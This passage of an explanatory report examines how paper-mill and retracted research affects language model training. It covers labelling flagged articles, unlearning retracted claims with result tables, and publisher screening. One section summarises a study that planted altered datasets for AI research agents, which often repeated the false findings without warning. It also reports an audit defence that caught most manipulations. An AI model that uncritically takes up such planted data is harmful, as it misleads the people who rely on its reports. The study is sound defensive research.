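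A developer can reduce these problems by having people check random samples of flagged papers from each country and field, and by setting a different threshold for flagging where false alarms are common. Using flagged papers less often in training, instead of deleting them, would also do less harm to work that was wrongly flagged.

### Keeping the text and adding a label

A developer could keep an article and put a label before it, such as "retracted: paper mill" or "flagged, not confirmed". The model could still learn from any sound parts of the article, such as its explanation of a standard method. It might also learn that a journal had withdrawn the finding, which it could not do if the developer deleted both the article and the retraction notice.

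Suppose the developer correctly labels all seven mill articles in the example with 12 papers. A model that learned to separate the two groups would give the following probabilities for the statement that the gene promotes stomach cancer:

| Label | Probability |
|---|---|
| No labels used in training | 75% |
| "Retracted: paper mill" | 100% |
| "No known problem" | 40% |

The label separates one kind of text from another without making the claim less probable in general, so the result depends on which label is in the prompt. Most users will not type one, so the developer would have to add "no known problem" to each prompt automatically, or train the model further to answer as though that label were there.

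For this to work, labels would also have to be accurate and consistent, and there would have to be enough labelled articles for the model to learn what a label means for the truth of a claim. If a developer split a long paper into several training examples, each would need its own label. A review that repeated a labelled paper's claim would need one too, or the model would learn the claim from the review. If many labels were wrong, the model might learn to distrust honest papers from the same hospitals.

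The experiments with source labels described earlier suggest that a model can learn to use them, but none used labels for retractions or paper mills. Gracia's side-by-side test showed that models can use a correction label in a prompt, though he notes that the test does not show what a label would do in training data. He proposes giving every document a field that points to any correction or retraction notice, so that developers can choose whether to remove, replace or mark the text.

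Research Information's *Why scholarly publishing needs a neutral governance body for the AI age* calls for a global system that would let software check whether a paper has been retracted or corrected and which version is authoritative. Crossref already supplies much of the retraction data. Publishers that sell their archives to AI companies could include this data with the articles, but it would cover only the mill articles that have already been caught.

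### Removing claims from a trained model

If a journal retracts a paper after training, the developer could try unlearning, which means changing a model so that it no longer produces particular knowledge, without training it again from the start. Paul and colleagues built a test called SciUnlearn to see whether this works for scientific claims. One part of the test uses 141 claims from 91 papers that journals retracted after 2024, for any reason. They built it as follows:

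1. They used the Retraction Watch database to find retracted papers in the original Dolma corpus.
2. GPT-5 extracted the main claims from each paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion.
3. They created eight questions for each claim, in four formats that included multiple choice and true or false. The expected answer was always the one that agreed with the retracted paper.
4. They put the questions to Olmo 3 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and kept those it answered as expected.
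5. They divided the remaining questions into two sets about the same claims.

Two sets of questions can show whether a model has lost a claim or only the answers to particular questions. If training the model to forget the answers in set 1 leaves its answers to set 2 unchanged, the model still has the claim.

One of the methods, gradient difference, trains the model to reduce this quantity:

a × (penalty on answers to keep) − b × (penalty on answers to forget)

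The penalty is −log p, as in pretraining, and a and b set the balance between keeping and forgetting. Training makes the answers to forget less probable because their penalty is subtracted. If an answer's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, its penalty rises from about 0.1 to 2.3. The penalty has no upper limit, so this method can keep changing the model long after an answer has become unlikely. Negative preference optimization (NPO) compares the model with its original version and changes it less once an answer has become much less probable than before. The table shows NPO combined with training on answers to keep.

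The scores are percentages of exact answers. MMLU is a general test of knowledge in many subjects.

| Model | Method and questions used | Set 1 | Set 2 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | None | 87.9 | 84.6 | 58.8 |
| | Gradient difference, set 1 | 44.6 | 78.5 | 58.9 |
| | Gradient difference, set 2 | 54.9 | 44.1 | 56.0 |
| | NPO, set 1 | 62.8 | 75.1 | 55.2 |
| | NPO, set 2 | 85.6 | 83.1 | 58.4 |
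| Llama 3 8B | None | 84.6 | 76.2 | 64.8 |
| | Gradient difference, set 1 | 67.9 | 75.4 | 64.7 |
| | Gradient difference, set 2 | 80.3 | 59.2 | 63.4 |
| | NPO, set 1 | 33.1 | 12.8 | 51.1 |
| | NPO, set 2 | 44.4 | 1.8 | 56.4 |

Forgetting one set mostly did not carry over to the other. Unlearning set 1 by gradient difference lowered Olmo's score on that set by 43 points, but its score on set 2 by only 6. The same method lowered Llama's scores by 17 points and 1 point, respectively.

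There were exceptions, but they also damaged the models in other ways. NPO lowered Llama's scores on both sets by at least 40 points, but also lowered its MMLU score by 14 points in one case and 8 in the other. Gradient difference on set 2 lowered Olmo's score on set 1 by 33 points, but also lowered its score on claims it was supposed to keep, from earlier papers that the retracted papers cited, from 87% to 68%.

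Llama's score of 1.8% raises a further problem, because a model that had forgotten the claims could still guess many answers correctly, with an even chance on each true-or-false question. A score near zero suggests that the model was avoiding the expected answers or no longer answering properly. In examples that Paul and colleagues give from another part of the test, models treated by every method answered "false" to true statements. A model that did this with a claim that gene A promotes cancer might respond that gene A suppresses cancer, which could be just as unfounded.

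Olmo's score of 88% before unlearning does not measure how often models absorb retracted claims, because Paul and colleagues had removed questions it got wrong. Llama's scores are probably also too high, since it was tested on questions that a similar model had already answered correctly. Some questions may have been easy to guess.

It is also uncertain whether Olmo learned the claims from the retracted papers. The researchers chose papers from the original Dolma corpus, but Olmo 3's training text uses a new collection of academic PDFs. To check whether Olmo had seen the chosen papers, they compared their questions with 97 samples from papers published in 2025. Olmo's average penalty was 0.24 on the test questions and 3.88 on the newer samples. This is consistent with Olmo having seen the older papers, but the screening had also favoured questions that Olmo found easy, which could explain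 some of the difference.

The results cover small models and only a few methods, so unlearning might work better on larger models or with newer techniques. To unlearn paper-mill claims, though, a developer needs a list of the false ones, and nobody has one for the articles that journals have not retracted. Removing individual claims might also leave the model with the general pattern that genes usually promote cancer. Training a new model on better-filtered text avoids the side effects of unlearning and doesn't require listing every claim, but it costs far more.

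### Checking sources while answering

Thelwall found that models recognise few retractions from their weights alone, but a chatbot can check its sources before using them. The strongest result for such checks comes from *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026), though it concerns false datasets rather than false papers.

The researchers tested three AI agents, programs that can search for data, analyse them and write a report without step-by-step instructions. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each of five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of driverless cars, they altered an existing dataset to support a false conclusion. They put the altered datasets in a private store that looked public to the agents. They then asked the agents to research each topic, but didn't mention any dataset in the request.

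The agents downloaded the altered data in 84% of 450 runs. In half of all runs, the final report repeated the false findings without a warning, and the agent noticed the manipulation in only 6%. The agents sometimes criticised the genuine dataset and accepted the altered one.

The researchers then tried two defences in a further 450 runs, divided equally between the defences and a comparison group. Telling the agent to act as a rigorous and honest scientist still left 17% of runs with a false conclusion. The other defence added an audit of each dataset's origins, in which the agent had to:

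- look for papers that used the dataset
- look for signs of use by other people, such as downloads
- test the numbers for statistical oddities
- compare the dataset with others on the subject
- consider whether somebody might have altered it.

With the audit, none of the 150 runs ended in a false conclusion that the agent had not questioned, though the true rate could be as high as about 2.5%. The agents used the altered data in 40% of the runs, but in 77% they detected the manipulation. Simple statistical oddities, such as impossible values, and disagreement with related datasets best predicted a high-risk verdict.

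A similar audit might work less well on paper-mill articles. Each altered dataset had a genuine original to compare it with. A mill article about an obscure gene may agree with every other paper on the subject because the same mill wrote them all. It may also cite real papers and appear in a respectable journal. Its raw data are usually unavailable, so the agent could not test them for oddities. The checks described earlier, such as whether a gene sequence matches its target, would be more useful. Developers would also need to know how often an audit rejects genuine papers.

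### Screening before publication

Publishers can stop a mill article before it reaches any training text. They use software to look for tortured phrases, duplicated images and text that resembles known mill articles. The STM Integrity Hub, a shared service run by the publishers' trade association, also checks for manuscripts sent to more than one publisher.

Some tools flag manuscripts that cite retracted papers. Mohasel Arjomandi tested how well such citations predict later retraction, using 10.5 million biomedical papers published from 2015 to 2023 and the retractions known by January 2024. By October 2026, journals had retracted 0.27% of the papers with one retracted reference, compared with 0.035% of those with none. Among papers from the same journal and year, those that cited retracted work had roughly three times the odds of a later retraction.

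Papers that cite retracted work are more likely to be retracted, but such citations are a poor reason to reject a paper. Of the papers that journals later retracted, 84% had cited no retracted work. Journals retracted only nine of the 1,000 papers with the most retracted references, partly because many of those papers were reviews, which cite a lot of work and are seldom retracted. Some of the other 991 may still be unsound, since journals are slow to act. A developer could hardly use this signal on text such as peS2o, where Gracia found reference lists in only 3 of 3,001 papers checked.

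Mills can also resubmit rejected manuscripts to other journals. If each journal independently catches 80% of mill manuscripts, a mill that tries up to five journals will place 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of its manuscripts. If all five use the same program and it always gives the same result for a given manuscript, only 20% will get through. But if that program wrongly flagged an honest author's manuscript, it would do so at every journal, and a mill with access to the program could keep editing a manuscript until it passed.

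Editors therefore need to check the evidence behind a flag. Chen and colleagues warn against using their system's predictions to reject manuscripts automatically. Asking for laboratory records takes time, but it gives honest authors a chance to clear themselves.
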